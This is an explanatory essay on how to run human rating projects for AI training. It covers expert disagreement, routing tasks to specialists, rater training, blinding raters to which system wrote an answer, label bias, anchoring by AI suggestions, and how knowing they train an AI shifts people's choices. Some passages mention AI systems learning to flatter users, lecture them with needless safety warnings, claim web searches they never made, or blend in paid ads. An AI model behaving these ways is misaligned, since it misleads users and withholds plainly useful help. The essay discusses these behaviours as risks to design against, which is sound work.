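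Narrow questions can produce much higher agreement. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, raters' pass-or-fail verdicts matched in 99.8% of comparisons. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), specific items about a medical consultation gave more repeatable rankings than several of the broader ratings. HealthBench's physicians also answered yes-or-no questions, but most of the criteria called for a value judgment, which was associated with slightly more disagreement. Narrow criteria presumably work best when they ask about something a rater can observe. Two experts can also agree that an answer meets a criterion they both think is bad.

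### Experts who think the rubric is wrong

Psychiatrists provide the clearest example of professional judgment overriding a shared standard. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. Although they shared a rubric and had calibrated their use of it, their inter-rater reliability was between 0.087 and 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually want as a minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a consistent standard would seem to matter most. On one five-point scale, two psychiatrists' average scores differed by as much as 1.69 points.

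In interviews, the psychiatrists described different approaches to their work, emphasizing safety, keeping the person engaged, or the person's culture, which suggested that they didn't disagree just because they were careless. Suppose one psychiatrist gives a 5 to an answer that tells the user to call an emergency line at once, and another gives it a 1 because it will probably end the conversation. The average is 3, so the system learns that the answer is mediocre, although neither psychiatrist thinks so.

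Averaging ratings from more experts gives a more reliable score, but even a very reliable average can combine incompatible ideas of good care. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling, reported a reliability of 0.20 to 0.26 for a single expert on most scales and gave rough estimates of 0.79 to 0.84 for a panel's average.

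Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that preserve disagreement. That makes sense if the psychiatrists are there to give evidence. If they're there to apply the company's standard, though, the company has to take clinical advice, choose an approach and put it in the instructions, because the system will have to give the user some answer.

Raters should discuss their disagreements first, because some turn out to be mistakes. Karpinska and colleagues had two of their teachers meet to re-rate the 60 items on which they had disagreed most. In about 20% of cases, one teacher disagreed with their own earlier rating. After discussing the remaining disputes, the teachers reached consensus on 80% of the stories. They also said that a standard rubric would have made the work much easier, so experts don't necessarily resent one.

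An expert who still thinks a rule is wrong can follow it without telling the developer, or quietly ignore it, which leaves two standards mixed in the data. No published study seems to measure how often experts do either. The developer can ask experts to apply the rule, then tick a box if they would have chosen differently and say why. It can train on the answers that follow the rule and use the objections to revise the guide.

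### Raters who don't understand the question

Generalists can have the opposite problem when a developer asks them to judge something they don't know enough to object to. In December 2024, Google changed the rules for contractors who rated Gemini's answers through GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background, who could previously have skipped a specialized question about cardiology.

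Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing TechCrunch's reporting, quotes the new guidance for contractors: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the domain knowledge. They could skip a task only if it was missing much of the information or contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to "someone better".

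Google replied that raters also judge things like style and format. It said their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording shouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, since raters were only judging what they understood.

The reply has some merit, since anyone can see that a table has lost its columns. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, describes earlier work in which crowdworkers could judge some qualities of a summary, but only experts could reliably judge whether it was useful or repeated itself. The rule is therefore defensible if the form asks about format separately and somebody reads the notes. If the form asks only which answer is better, a rater's opinion of the layout is recorded as a judgment about the cardiology.

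Suppose that 20 of 100 raters know some cardiology, and 90% of them choose the correct answer. The other 80 judge by presentation, and only 35% of them choose it. The correct answer gets 18 + 28 = 46 votes and loses. If all 80 pass, it wins with 90% of the remaining votes. If half of them pass, it gets 32 votes out of 60 and still wins. If only a quarter pass, it loses with 39 out of 80.

Google says it didn't train directly on the ratings, which would limit the damage. But a company that uses such ratings to compare two versions of its system could still conclude that the worse one is better at cardiology.

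### Routing tasks and letting raters pass

Developers can send each question to someone who knows the subject. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA did this for a public set of more than 40,000 comparisons. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency for tasks in other languages. NVIDIA also adapted the instructions, telling programmers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed established style, and language specialists to penalize answers in the wrong language. All raters could search the web but couldn't use AI tools.

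Agreement was high in every group, with weighted kappas from 0.857 to 0.897. The general raters reached 0.896, so the figures don't show that specialists are better. NVIDIA also calculated the figures after keeping the three most similar ratings of each pair and discarding pairs with large disagreements. It didn't have general raters judge the specialists' tasks, so the value of routing those tasks to specialists remains unmeasured.

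The specialists' ratings also differed by vendor. Raters from Scale AI, who did everything except the multilingual tasks, usually called one answer clearly better, while raters from a second vendor, Translated, tended to rate the two answers as nearly tied. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors had trained people to use the scale differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. A developer that routes tasks to several groups should give them all the same practice pairs, or it may mistake a vendor's habits for a difference between subject areas.

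Tasks are easier to route by subject than by difficulty. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians agreed fairly well on whether answers were correct (average kappa 0.61) but much less on how difficult the questions were (0.21). Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't use features such as an answer's length to predict which HealthBench cases physicians would disagree on. It may be better to have two people rate a task and bring in a specialist if they disagree, although this won't catch two generalists making the same mistake.

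The specialist needn't always be a person. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) checked medical answers in Google's search results, but its coders had no clinical training, so it used GPT-4.1 to apply criteria that physicians had written. On a sample of 3,000 judgments, the model agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other. The two AI judges in Chi and colleagues' study also agreed substantially with the clinically trained raters. In both cases the experts' knowledge went into the criteria, where a mistake would affect every answer.

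An "outside my knowledge" button is cheaper than hiring specialists in advance, and it shows where the developer needs them. It should be separate from "can't tell", which even a cardiologist might choose if the user left something out. A serious weakness of the button is that it relies on raters to realize what they don't know. A rater who has never heard of withdrawal seizures won't realize that advice to "stop drinking tonight" needs a doctor's review. The developer should therefore send obviously medical questions to clinicians from the start. It should also pay raters for the time they spend on a question before passing, because otherwise they have a reason to guess.

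### What training and reference material can add

Brief training can change what raters look for without making them much better at the task. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked online workers whether a person or GPT-3 had written a text. Separate groups got no training, extra written instructions, three practice texts with the answers explained, or three practice pairs.

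| Training | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written instructions | 52% |
| Practice texts with feedback | 55% |
| Practice pairs with feedback | 53% |

Only the practice texts produced a significant improvement, but the improvement wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. In samples of the workers' explanations, the share of reasons that concerned content rose from about 25% to 50% after practice. Agreement between workers stayed close to chance.

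Raters who know they're supposed to judge substance may leave style out of their written reasons even when it affects their choices, so developers should be careful about taking reassurance from those reasons. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that only 5.9% of the written reasons mentioned style, and takes this as a sign that its advice to focus on substance had worked. The advice may have worked, but the figure could also be low because raters didn't report style's influence on them.

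Three practice texts may be too few. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale. Longer training can work when the skill is narrow. *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features* cites a study in which students, after three hours of training, recognized malaria-infected blood cells almost as accurately as experts. Spotting one kind of cell is much easier to teach than judging any medical answer a chatbot might give, so practice is most promising for teaching raters to spot a specific, recurring fault.

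Reference material works better for facts that raters would otherwise have to know. Most evidence on how to present it comes from medical images. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) gave 156 professional labelers and 708 Mechanical Turk workers one of three guides to marking surgical instruments in images: a short text, a longer text, or the longer text with pictures.

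The longer text alone didn't help. With pictures, the odds of missing an instrument completely were 0.37 times the odds with the short text. Who did the work mattered more than which guide they used, since a professional's odds of such an error were 0.09 times those of a Mechanical Turk worker. Pictures reduced these errors by 34% among professionals and 14% among Mechanical Turk workers, although they improved the typical Mechanical Turk worker's accuracy more than the typical professional's. For text raters, the equivalent of a picture might be an answer with the dangerous sentence highlighted, but nobody seems to have tested that.

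This experiment seems to come closest to varying both the briefing and the raters' expertise, but its professionals were experienced at labelling, not trained in medicine, and they weren't comparing AI answers. Other studies hold the briefing constant. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), for example, gave three communication experts the same criteria and questions as crowdworkers. Comparing their ratings can show what difference expertise makes, but not whether experts need different instructions. No published study seems to vary both briefing and subject knowledge for comparisons of AI answers, so any advice on writing separate briefings is an inference.

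### One standard, different supporting notes

Clinicians and generalists rating answers to the wine question should get the same definition of a good answer, though the rest of their briefings can differ. If each group had its own definition, the developer couldn't tell whether a difference in their ratings came from medical knowledge or from the wording.

The clinicians' version can leave out the explanation of alcohol withdrawal and should instead explain how to use the scale, with 10 to 20 practice pairs, and what to do when a rater disagrees with a rule. When clinicians judge safety, the generalists' version only needs to cover clarity and tone. If the developer has no clinicians as raters, it can add a short reference note saying that heavy drinkers may need medical supervision to stop. A clinician should write the note, and generalists should still be able to skip pairs they can't judge.

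Clinicians need the facts about the system as much as other raters do. Karpinska and colleagues didn't tell the teachers who rated stories for them that a machine had written some of the stories, and the teachers spent time looking for the author's intention in passages that made no sense. Similarly, a doctor who assumes the system has the user's medical records will mark it down for asking what medication the user takes.

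## Hiding who wrote an answer and which result is expected

A clinician rating answers to the wine question needs to know that the system can't see the user's medical records. Knowing that answer A came from the new version would only hint at which answer the company wants to win. Keeping such hints from the people making the judgments is called blinding. Developers can hide which system wrote each answer, which result they expect, or both.

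### Setting up a blind comparison

The developer first replaces the writers' names with "A" and "B", and any filenames or icons with neutral ones. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had people compare short passages by the writer Raymond Queneau with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. They also deleted telltale phrases from GPT-4's passages, such as the opening "Here is the rewritten version:". People in the blind group didn't see the word "AI" in the task or its instructions.

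Software should then choose at random which answer goes on the left. If the new version's answer always appeared on the right, raters would soon learn its patterns, and a rater who tends to pick the right-hand answer would seem to prefer the new version. AI judges need random ordering too. Ai, Liu and colleagues (*LLMAdBench*, 2026) showed eight AI judges the same pairs in both orders, and even the most consistent judge gave inconsistent verdicts about 24% of the time.

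Raters can also work out which version is which from the schedule. If a new batch of tasks arrives the day after an announcement about an upgrade, they'll guess that the unfamiliar answers are the new ones. Mixing old and new versions in every batch prevents this. Including some pairs in which both answers come from the old version also helps, since a consistent preference for one side of those pairs can only come from the screen layout or the raters.

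The people who supervise raters shouldn't know which version the company hopes will win either. *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile*, an article on surgical trials, describes the Pygmalion effect, in which investigators who are looking for a response tend to see it even when it isn't there. Supervisors on a rating project can pass on their expectations without meaning to. If a supervisor mostly sends back ratings that favor the old version, raters will learn what the company wants without being told. Someone outside the project should keep the list of which version wrote each answer until the ratings are in.

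### Where blinding leaks

OpenAI tried to blind the experts who compared AI systems' work with that of human professionals for *GDPval*. It removed the systems' names from filenames but didn't change the style or content of the work. OpenAI's own systems often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

A developer can easily replace "Grok" with "the assistant". Style is harder to hide because it's part of what raters are supposed to judge, and editing it out would leave them with a different answer from the one a user would get.

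Removing names won't stop a strong AI judge from recognizing whose system wrote an answer when the answers come from the biggest companies. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave AI models single stories, news articles and opinion pieces and asked which company's system had written each one. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for no more than 35% of texts from eight other developers. Two versions of one company's system are presumably harder to tell apart.

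Human raters probably recognize much less, but someone who reads one system's answers all day may learn its habits. *Pron vs Prompt* (2024) examined whether literature experts learned to recognize GPT-4's writing while rating texts without knowing who wrote each one, and suggests that AI fiction may have recognizable traits.

Recognizing the source of a text may change whether people prefer it. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), ten annotators chose between unlabeled human and AI texts. Those who could reliably spot the human text generally preferred it, while those who couldn't tended to prefer the AI text. But people who are good at spotting AI text may have different tastes, so this doesn't prove that recognition changed their preferences.

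Medical researchers check whether blinding worked by asking assessors to guess who had which treatment. The Bang blinding index, a common score, is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones, so 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 means everyone guessed correctly. In *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back possible?*, a small trial with students, the assessors scored 0.09 and −0.10 for the two treatment groups. On a rating project, if 60 of 100 raters correctly named the new version, 25 named the wrong one and 15 said they didn't know, the index would be 0.35.

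Correct guesses about which version wrote an answer wouldn't prove a leak. Raters may assume that the better answer comes from the newer version, and they'd often be right if that version is better. The developer should ask raters what gave the version away, but only after the last task, because the question encourages them to look for clues.

### How far a label can move a preference

In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues collected 16,200 judgments from Mechanical Turk workers on pairs of texts, one by a person and one by an AI system. Some workers saw no labels, some saw the texts correctly labeled "Human Generated" and "AI Generated", and some saw those labels swapped. Haverals and Martin used the same three conditions with 556 people, who chose the passage that better matched a given style. The table shows how often people chose the text that a human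 had actually written.

| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasive writing (Zhu and colleagues) | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |
| Literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI's texts in every row. With correct labels, they preferred the human's. For news summaries, a reward model trained on the choices made without labels would score the human summary about 0.20 below the AI's, while one trained on the choices made with correct labels would score it 0.44 above. The summaries were the same, so the labels caused the reversal.

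The workers in Zhu and colleagues' unlabelled group also guessed which text was human, and were right only 50% to 57% of the time, so their dislike of "AI" text can't have come from anything obviously worse in it. But asking them to guess made them think about AI, so this group was less blind than Haverals and Martin's.

Swapping the labels moved choices by 32 to 37 percentage points in one study and 14 in the other. The studies used different people, texts and questions, so it is unclear which of these explains the gap. In Haverals and Martin's study, the AI judges were more biased than the people. Thirteen AI models chose Queneau's passage 70.2% of the time with correct labels and 35.9% with swapped ones. Without labels, they were almost evenly split. Developers who show an AI judge the name of each system are likely to get similarly biased judgments.

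These experiments apply most directly when raters compare an AI system with a person, as the experts did in *GDPval*. Most raters compare two AI answers. *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024) offers some evidence about that case. When readers learned who had written each story synopsis, the AI's scores fell and the human scores stayed about the same. When readers believed that an AI had written every synopsis, both the AI and human synopses lost points for readability and understandability. A prejudice that lowers both scores about equally would mostly cancel out when raters compare two AI answers.

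Raters can also be prejudiced about particular companies or the word "new". Experiments that label two AI answers "new version" and "old version" are hard to find, and the effect may well be smaller than for "human" and "AI". But when two answers are close in quality, even a small bias can change which one a rater prefers, and removing the names takes very little effort.

### What doctors see when they know the treatment

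The best evidence on how expectations affect judgments comes from medicine, where an assessor may judge whether a wound has healed while knowing that the patient had the new treatment. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues found 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which one assessor knew the treatment and another judged the same outcome without knowing it.

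For each trial, the researchers calculated two odds ratios, one from the blinded assessors' ratings and one from the unblinded assessors'. An odds ratio here is the odds of failure with the new treatment divided by the odds without it, so a figure below 1 means the treatment appeared to help. They then divided the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one. The average result was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. If blinded assessors put the odds ratio at 0.80, unblinded assessors would on average put it at about 0.51, so a 20% reduction in the odds of failure would look like a reduction of about half.

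In the typical trial, correcting the verdict on only 3% of patients would have removed the difference. Similarly, if three of 100 raters on a rating project switched their votes to the new version, its 49–51 loss would become a 52–48 win.

Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the typical trial. But unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among patients who had the new treatment, and only 18% fewer among the rest. So a developer can't take good agreement as a sign that its raters are unbiased.

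Other reviews found a smaller effect. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pooled studies that compared blinded trials with unblinded ones, mixing objective and subjective outcomes, and found an average ratio of 1.01, which is practically no effect. The same review reports 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, but that figure comes from Hróbjartsson and colleagues. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found a ratio of 1.00 across 858 trials, and 1.01 for subjective outcomes. However, differences between trials other than blinding can hide an effect. The 2012 result is better evidence because comparing two assessors of the same patients avoids most of that problem, although its wide interval leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

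*Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* concludes that a lack of blinding can bias subjective outcomes, and that the size and direction of the bias are unpredictable. A developer can't subtract a bias afterwards without knowing how big it is and which system it favors, and *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably correct for it.

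Raters differ somewhat from these assessors. Someone running a trial may have spent years on the treatment, whereas a contractor on Katya's project didn't know whose system it was and had no obvious reason to care which version won. A contractor who does know might still want to please the client. Assessors also judged one patient at a time, while raters can compare both answers side by side, which may make them rely less on expectations. Hróbjartsson and colleagues' review included no clearly objective outcomes, such as death, so it has little bearing on objective judgments such as whether a program runs. The medical evidence is a good reason to hide which version the developer hopes will win, but the 36% figure isn't a forecast of how far off raters would be.

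### Facts about origin that correct a judgment

Hiding everything about where a text came from would be a mistake, because some of it tells raters what they're reading.

Ai and colleagues studied one such fact, that someone had paid for part of an answer. They took 258 conversations with a chatbot and put the same advertisement before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared every pair of positions, with and without the word "Sponsored" on the ad. Each position received a score for overall preference, and the four scores added up to 1.

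Without the label, people liked the ad best when it came late in the answer. That position scored 0.352, compared with 0.281 for an ad after the answer. With the label, the late position fell to 0.252 and the position after the answer rose to 0.364. Leaving out ties, the late position would win about 56% of direct comparisons between the two without the label and 41% with it.

Raters should see the ad label here if users will see it. It marks the ad without revealing who wrote the answer, and it is relevant because readers who don't see it could mistake a paid recommendation for advice. Training on choices made without the label would reward a system for putting ads where they blend in.

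*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives a more striking example. In African American English, a dialect that many African Americans and some other people use, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". A public tool for detecting toxic language scored the first sentence at 95% and the second below 10%. The researchers also trained a classifier on people's labels for tweets. It marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

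They then had Mechanical Turk workers rate 1,351 tweets, with different workers in each of three groups. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

| What workers knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| The tweet's likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| The writer's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

On average, both kinds of information significantly lowered workers' ratings of whether a tweet could offend someone. Only information about race significantly lowered their ratings of whether the tweet offended them.

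A dialect affects what words mean, so knowing the dialect can correct a misreading. But the experiment had no correct ratings to compare against, so we can't tell how many of the changed ratings were corrections. About 75% of the workers described themselves as white, and Sap and colleagues point out that workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The workers also read extra instructions about dialect and race, so the label may not have caused all of the change.

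The same information could have the opposite effect on different raters. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey, warns that this kind of prompting can feed people's implicit biases. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research in which people with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Telling such raters that a writer is probably Black might make them even more likely to do so. It would be safer to explain the words, for example with a note that "his ass" can mean "him", which would let raters understand the sentence without asking them to think about the writer's race.

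### Suggestions from an AI

An AI's proposed label, score or critique anchors raters by suggesting a particular verdict, which makes it a stronger hint than a company's name.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of AI-suggested labels on 410 people recruited online. In the main experiment, participants read quotes from community conversations in New York and chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" about vaccines. One group worked alone. The others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 as plain text, as text marked "from AI", or already highlighted on the form.

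Five people judged each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. People who didn't see GPT-4's suggested labels chose only 40% of them. When people saw the suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%, even when they knew the suggestions came from an AI. All five people agreed with 8% of the suggested labels when they worked without seeing them, and with 38% when the form highlighted them.

GPT-4 then looked much more accurate. The researchers scored it with F1, which is 1 when a model finds every correct label and adds no wrong ones. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels from people working alone, and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as plain text. If a developer lets raters see an AI's verdicts and then uses their ratings to test that AI, the test partly measures the AI's agreement with itself.

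Raters might not notice the effect of suggestions. People who saw them were more confident than those who didn't and failed check questions about as often, so neither confidence nor ordinary checks would have revealed the effect. The suggestions didn't save time either. People took 54 seconds per quote on their own and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's help, though those with help also had to answer an extra question about it.

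Some of the change may have been an improvement. With 20 labels to remember, people could easily miss one that GPT-4 caught, and the study had no expert labels to show which labels were right. Raters choosing between two answers have fewer options to forget, so they may gain less from a suggestion. They may also be less easily influenced by one, but we can't tell from this experiment.

Even an AI that is more accurate than any individual rater can make the group less accurate. In the earlier example, three doctors were each right 70% of the time, and the majority of their independent answers was right 78.4% of the time. If all three copied an AI that is right 75% of the time, their majority would also be right only 75% of the time, and their answers would add no information to the AI's.

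A developer can avoid this by never showing raters the AI's suggestions, and should withhold them whenever it wants raters' own opinions or plans to use the ratings to test an AI judge. Showing them before raters answer makes more sense if the developer has already found that the AI outperforms the majority vote of raters working independently on that kind of task, though it should then also ask why it still needs the raters.

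As a middle option, raters can record a choice, see the AI's critique and then choose again. Schroeder and colleagues compared suggestions shown first with no suggestions, so they didn't test this option. The first choice stays independent, and raters can still choose differently the second time if the AI spots a mistake they missed. But they may stick to their first choice out of pride, or rush it because they know help is coming. The developer can test for rushing by withholding the critique on a random tenth of tasks, without telling raters in advance which ones. It can also check both choices against expert-verified answers, and train on the second only if it's right more often.

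The critique should give raters a claim they can check, such as "The dose in answer A is twice the maximum on the packet", instead of a score like "A: 4/10". Skywork's notes on what a good answer should contain were closer to checkable claims, since they didn't need to include a verdict on which answer was better.

### Telling context from a cue

Developers can sort most of these cases by imagining that a fact moves from one answer to the other while the wording of both stays the same. If a careful rater who follows the instructions should then judge the answers differently, the fact is relevant context. Otherwise, it's a cue, and the developer should hide it. The dialect of a tweet, for example, is context because the same words can mean something else in another dialect.

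The statement "Answer A comes from the new version" is a cue, because the advice about alcohol would be just as safe or dangerous if B came from the new version instead. Supervisors shouldn't have this information either.

"The system that wrote A could search the web, and the one that wrote B couldn't" is context because it affects whether claims in the answers are true. For example, "I've checked the pharmacy's website" in A would be false if only B's system could search. But if only the new version can search, raters can also tell from the statement which answer is new. The developer should show a log of the tools used for each answer, in the same format and with no system names. Some raters will still guess which version is new, but that will do less damage than leaving raters unable to spot an invented web search.

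In the statement "An AI judge prefers B because A recommends too high a dose", the judge's preference is a cue because it doesn't affect the quality of either answer, but the claim about the dose matters if it's true. Raters should see that claim after their first choice, without the judge's preference and with a link to a source for the correct dose so that they can check it.

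## Telling raters how their answers will be used

Telling raters that their comparisons will train the next version of a system can change which answers they choose, even though it doesn't indicate which answer should win. People may pick one answer for themselves and another as an example for a machine to copy. A developer can also explain how the training algorithm interprets each choice. These two disclosures raise different problems, and researchers have studied them separately.

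### What people do when they know they're training an AI

The best evidence on the first disclosure comes from the ultimatum game, which economists use to study fairness. One player proposes a way to split some money, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject small offers, even though someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people each accept or reject 24 offers, ranging from $1 to $6 out of $10. About half learned that their decisions would train an AI they would face in a later session. In every round, they saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" as a reminder. The others heard nothing about training. People who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $1 to $3, but the two groups responded similarly to higher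 offers.

They might have been giving up a little money to get better offers later. So in a second experiment, with about 335 people, the researchers told one group that only other participants would face the AI. This group rejected low offers about as often as people who would face the AI themselves. TRIADS, the institute at Washington University in St. Louis that funded the work, reports very similar results from another version in which nobody in the study would face the AI.

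The 2023 paper shows the acceptance rates only in graphs, but the size of the effect can be estimated from the reported test statistics. On low offers, the training group differed from the control group by about 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, the two training groups differed from the control group by 0.62 and 0.69. These are small to moderate shifts. The researchers paid people 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a low offer cost 15 cents at most. People might be less principled if more money were at stake.

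A larger paper, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), reports the same shift across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers removed the webcam icon from one experiment in case it made people feel watched. People still gave up money to make the AI fairer, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*.

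When participants played again two or three days later, the researchers told them explicitly that they were no longer training an AI, but those who had trained one in the first session kept playing the same way. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behavior had become a habit, though some participants may have wanted to be consistent. In either case, a rater who moves from a training project to another kind of project may keep judging as they did before.

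The effect could be smaller for raters than for players of this game, because someone comparing two chatbot answers is already judging how a chatbot should behave, whereas players were acting for themselves until they heard about the AI. But it could be larger, because raters lose no money by choosing differently, so it's easier for them to set a good example. The direction of the shift is also harder to predict, because a good answer about someone's drinking is less obvious than a fair split of $10. No published experiment seems to have told a random half of raters, but not the rest, that their comparisons of AI answers would train a system.

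### Do people plan the shift?

If people think carefully about how to train an AI, a developer might expect them to respond to a careful explanation. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) tested whether people think carefully by changing what the AI would learn. The AI would now learn to respond to offers that either the participants or other people would make in a later session.

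A participant who accepted a low offer got some money immediately and also taught the AI to accept low offers, which would help when it was the participant's turn to propose a split. Across three experiments, people rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers infer that people mostly relied on intuition, guided by social norms, instead of working out which choice would earn them more money.

The experiments do more to rule out greed as a motive than to rule out careful thought. Someone could work out exactly how much money they would lose by rejecting an offer and decide that a fair AI was worth it. The 2024 experiments didn't ask people why they played as they did, and Kool had already cautioned in WashU's account of them that mentioning AI training might just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers without much thought for the consequences.

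If the intuitive explanation applies to raters, a sentence about training reminds them of a norm more than it gives them information to reason with. The wording could affect which norm they think of. "Your choices will teach a system used by children" and "your choices will teach a system used by doctors" would presumably bring different norms to mind, even if both were true.

### Bias, or a better account of what people want?

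Treiman and colleagues see the shift as a problem for algorithms that are supposed to learn people's unbiased preferences. Treiman gave GovTech the example of someone who drives especially carefully because their driving will train a self-driving car. In a city where people often run short yellow lights, a car that had learned only from perfect driving might be more dangerous, because it would share the road with people who don't drive that way.

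On the other hand, people's ordinary behavior is often a poor guide to what they want from a machine. Someone who drives too fast may still want a taxi that keeps to the speed limit. In the candle-business example, a rater might enjoy reading "What a brave move!" but not want a system that says it to everyone who has just quit a job. If the rater knows that their choice will train the system, they may pick the answer with the arithmetic instead, which looks more like a considered opinion than a bias.

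How to interpret the shift depends on what the developer is trying to find out. If it wants to predict what users will enjoy, the shift is a bias. If it's asking raters how a system should behave, they can't answer properly without knowing that the system will learn from them, especially if they represent the public. Raters who apply the developer's written standard shouldn't change their answers at all, because the developer has already decided what the system should learn.

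Even raters who are supposed to say how a system should behave can try too hard to be responsible. Suppose a user asks for a mayonnaise recipe. A rater who would personally want just the recipe might choose an answer with two paragraphs on salmonella, because that seems more responsible to teach a machine. Enough choices like this would produce another system that lectures people. An informed preference is better only if the rater would still be happy with the result as a user. Developers could test this by training a system on each kind of choice and letting the raters use both without knowing which is which.

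A cheaper way is to ask raters both "Which answer would you rather get?" and "Which answer should the system learn to give?" When their replies differ, the developer can see whether raters are correcting a weakness of their own, as with flattery, or performing, as with the salmonella warning. Answering the second question may affect how raters answer the first on later tasks, so the developer should put each question to different raters if it can afford to.

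### A notice that nobody reads

Developers who tell raters how their ratings will be used often do so in a consent form. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) examined whether this is enough to change behavior. In the first of two experiments, some participants in the ultimatum game could choose whether their decisions would train an AI, and could read about how it would use them. Most opted in, but most didn't read the information. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers, while those who opted in without reading it played much like people who knew nothing about the training.

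In the second experiment, people spent about as long reading a detailed notice as a brief one and changed their behavior about as much, so a developer gains little by explaining at length. The comparison between readers and non-readers is less certain, because people chose whether to read, and those who care about fairness may also be more likely to read about how an AI will treat others.

If only some raters read the notice, the data will mix informed and uninformed ratings. Suppose that 60% of raters who aren't thinking about training prefer the flattering answer to the candle seller, but only 40% of raters who have read the notice do. If 30% read it, the flattering answer gets 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54% of the choices, and the system learns to flatter even though informed raters would have taught it not to. A sentence on the rating screen would reach everyone, and it would be closer to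 the 2023 experiments, in which a reminder appeared in every round.

### How an algorithm reads a choice

The participants in the 2023 experiments knew that an AI would learn from their choices, but not what it would learn to do. Treiman and colleagues point out that it might have learned to make fair offers, to maximize its own winnings or to minimize the participants' winnings, and they suspect that people would play differently if they knew the AI's goal. The corresponding question in rating projects is how the algorithm interprets a rater's preference.

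Explaining how a rater's choice will be used is fairly simple when the rater compares two complete answers to a single prompt, since the algorithm just gives the chosen answer a higher score. It is harder when raters compare recordings of unfinished work. Suppose two agents each try to cancel three subscriptions, and both recordings stop after a minute. One agent has cancelled the easiest subscription. The other has cancelled nothing, but has recovered the lost password it needs for all three. A rater could prefer the first agent for its results or the second for its decisions, and if the algorithm assumes the wrong reason, it will misinterpret the rater's choice.

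*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with a vehicle on a grid. In a simplified version, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 point and can be collected once, and reaching the goal adds 50. The goal is six moves away, with no coins on the direct route. Two recordings show three moves each. In A, the vehicle drives directly away from the goal and picks up a coin, while in B it drives straight towards the goal.

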